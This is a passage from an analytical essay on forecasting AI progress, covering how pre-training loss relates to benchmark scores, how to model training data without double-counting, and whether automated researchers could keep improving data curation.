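| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models and the second-lowest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

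Kaplan also warns that developers could alter the measured loss by changing the training setup or the test format. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to do this and to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because each measures on its own code, but the shapes of their curves can be.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution by showing that a more accurate model can have a higher loss if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy. For example, on questions with two possible answers, one model might assign the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 80 percent of them and 0.4 on the rest, for an average loss of 0.59. A more confident model might assign the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90 percent of them and 0.001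 on the rest. The second model is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from the few confident mistakes.

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, METR tentatively suggests that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those of a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks with little change in its loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output tokens at some times and mostly from pre-training at others, which would keep the trend in capability fairly steady.

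Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the two contributions. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores to release date and the loss of the underlying pre-trained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

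Pre-training data explains only part of the other half, because lower loss also comes from more compute and better recipes. But some of what Ivanov counts as progress at fixed loss may also come from pre-training text, since Nait Saada and colleagues found that text resembling the tests can raise scores without lowering average loss. Ivanov's sample is small, and he is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models. His estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which supports his result but doesn't show that OpenAI's curve would look the same on web text.

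### Data as a stock, a multiplier or part of a trend

A forecast can represent data as a stock that limits how many unique tokens a run can use, but a forecaster who does this risks counting repetition twice. The 300 trillion tokens estimated by Villalobos and colleagues already include repeats. Applying the formula for four passes to that figure gives a supply of 1,100 trillion, which is almost four times too high. The formula should start from the 75 trillion unique tokens.

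Data can also enter as a multiplier on compute. By the argument above, text worth m times as much per token is equivalent to m times the compute, so a forecaster should apply m to the tokens or to the compute, but never to both. A multiplier measured with fresh text also becomes too high once the text has to repeat. Suppose that a stricter filter keeps the best third of the 75 trillion tokens, and that each of these is worth twice the average. With 600 tokens per parameter, the repetition formula gives:

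| Compute (operations) | Effective data, all 75 trillion | Effective data, best 25 trillion | Multiplier from the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100 trillion | 186 trillion | 1.9 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 215 trillion | 361 trillion | 1.7 |
| 10²⁹ | 1,150 trillion | 820 trillion | 0.7 |

The same filter gives nearly a twofold gain in the smallest run but a loss in the largest. The last row involves 126 passes over the filtered text, and overfitting would probably make that result even worse. A forecaster who extrapolated a constant multiplier of 2 would be wrong by almost a factor of three.

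Many forecasts include the effect of data in a general trend instead of modeling it separately. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares several such methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from the release date or the logarithm of training compute. Others first use the date or compute to predict a general measure of capability, then predict the benchmark score from that measure. A trend fitted to release dates already includes the effect of every past improvement in text. A trend fitted to compute largely does too, because compute grew and text improved over the same years, and the fit can't separate their effects.

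If an estimate of algorithmic progress already includes data, adding a separate allowance for data counts it twice. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress, including data, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.51 a year that Patel and Han found for data gives 4.2. After four years, the resulting forecast of effective compute is 5.2 times too high.

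A forecast that uses a single trend can also count the benefit of compute twice. In Davidson's invented example, mixtures of experts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a forecaster multiplies the factor of 4 by all the growth in compute, part of the benefit of that growth is included in both numbers. Filtering has the opposite problem because its gain is largest in small runs.

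A careful forecaster would therefore estimate recipe gains from experiments that hold the text fixed and data gains from experiments that hold the recipe fixed, both near the scale of interest. They would apply the data multiplier only while fresh text lasts, and after that would use the number of unique tokens and a repetition formula. Reinforcement learning would need a separate term. Few forecasters have all these measurements. For those with only public figures, a single trend is often better, provided they don't count data gains a second time by adding them to it.

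Forecasting from a single trend assumes that the causes of past progress will continue, which is doubtful for text. Part of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better pages from the existing web.

### Can automated researchers keep improving the data?

According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that many past improvements in training text look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error, changing the data, training a model and checking its performance each time. If he is right, data progress could speed up a great deal once AI systems do most AI research.

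The trial runs can take little compute. A thousand runs of 10¹⁹ operations total 10²², a ten-thousandth of the compute for a 10²⁶ run. Data work also divides easily among many researchers, since one can test a new filter while another tests a way of rewriting pages. AI systems could also do work that would take human researchers too long by hand, such as reading millions of discarded pages to find out what a filter wrongly removes.

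Compute could still limit this. The filters that do best in small runs are too strict for large models, and a hundred trials at 10²³ operations each would take 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the same 10²⁶ run. Davidson thinks the doubling in research speed rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress, but still finds it plausible that compute will become a limit later.

Patel and Han raise a different worry, that there is a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed set of data. Suppose that a fifth of a corpus is useful and the rest is worthless. A perfect filter would make the average token five times as useful. Once a developer has raised the useful share from 20 to 80 percent, a fourfold gain, a perfect filter could add only another 25 percent. Faster research would help developers reach this fivefold limit sooner but would not raise it.

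Rewriting has no such simple ceiling, because it changes the text instead of choosing from it. Automated researchers could also write material the web lacks, such as worked solutions that a program has checked or reports of experiments they have run. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect the gains from synthetic data to run out, but they think the main source of pre-training progress would stall if those gains ended.

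Developers could look for diminishing returns in their own records. If they trained a model on each year's new corpus, using the same recipe and the same large budget, they could check whether the gain shrank from year to year. Comparing selected text with rewritten text in the same runs would show whether only the gains from selection were shrinking.
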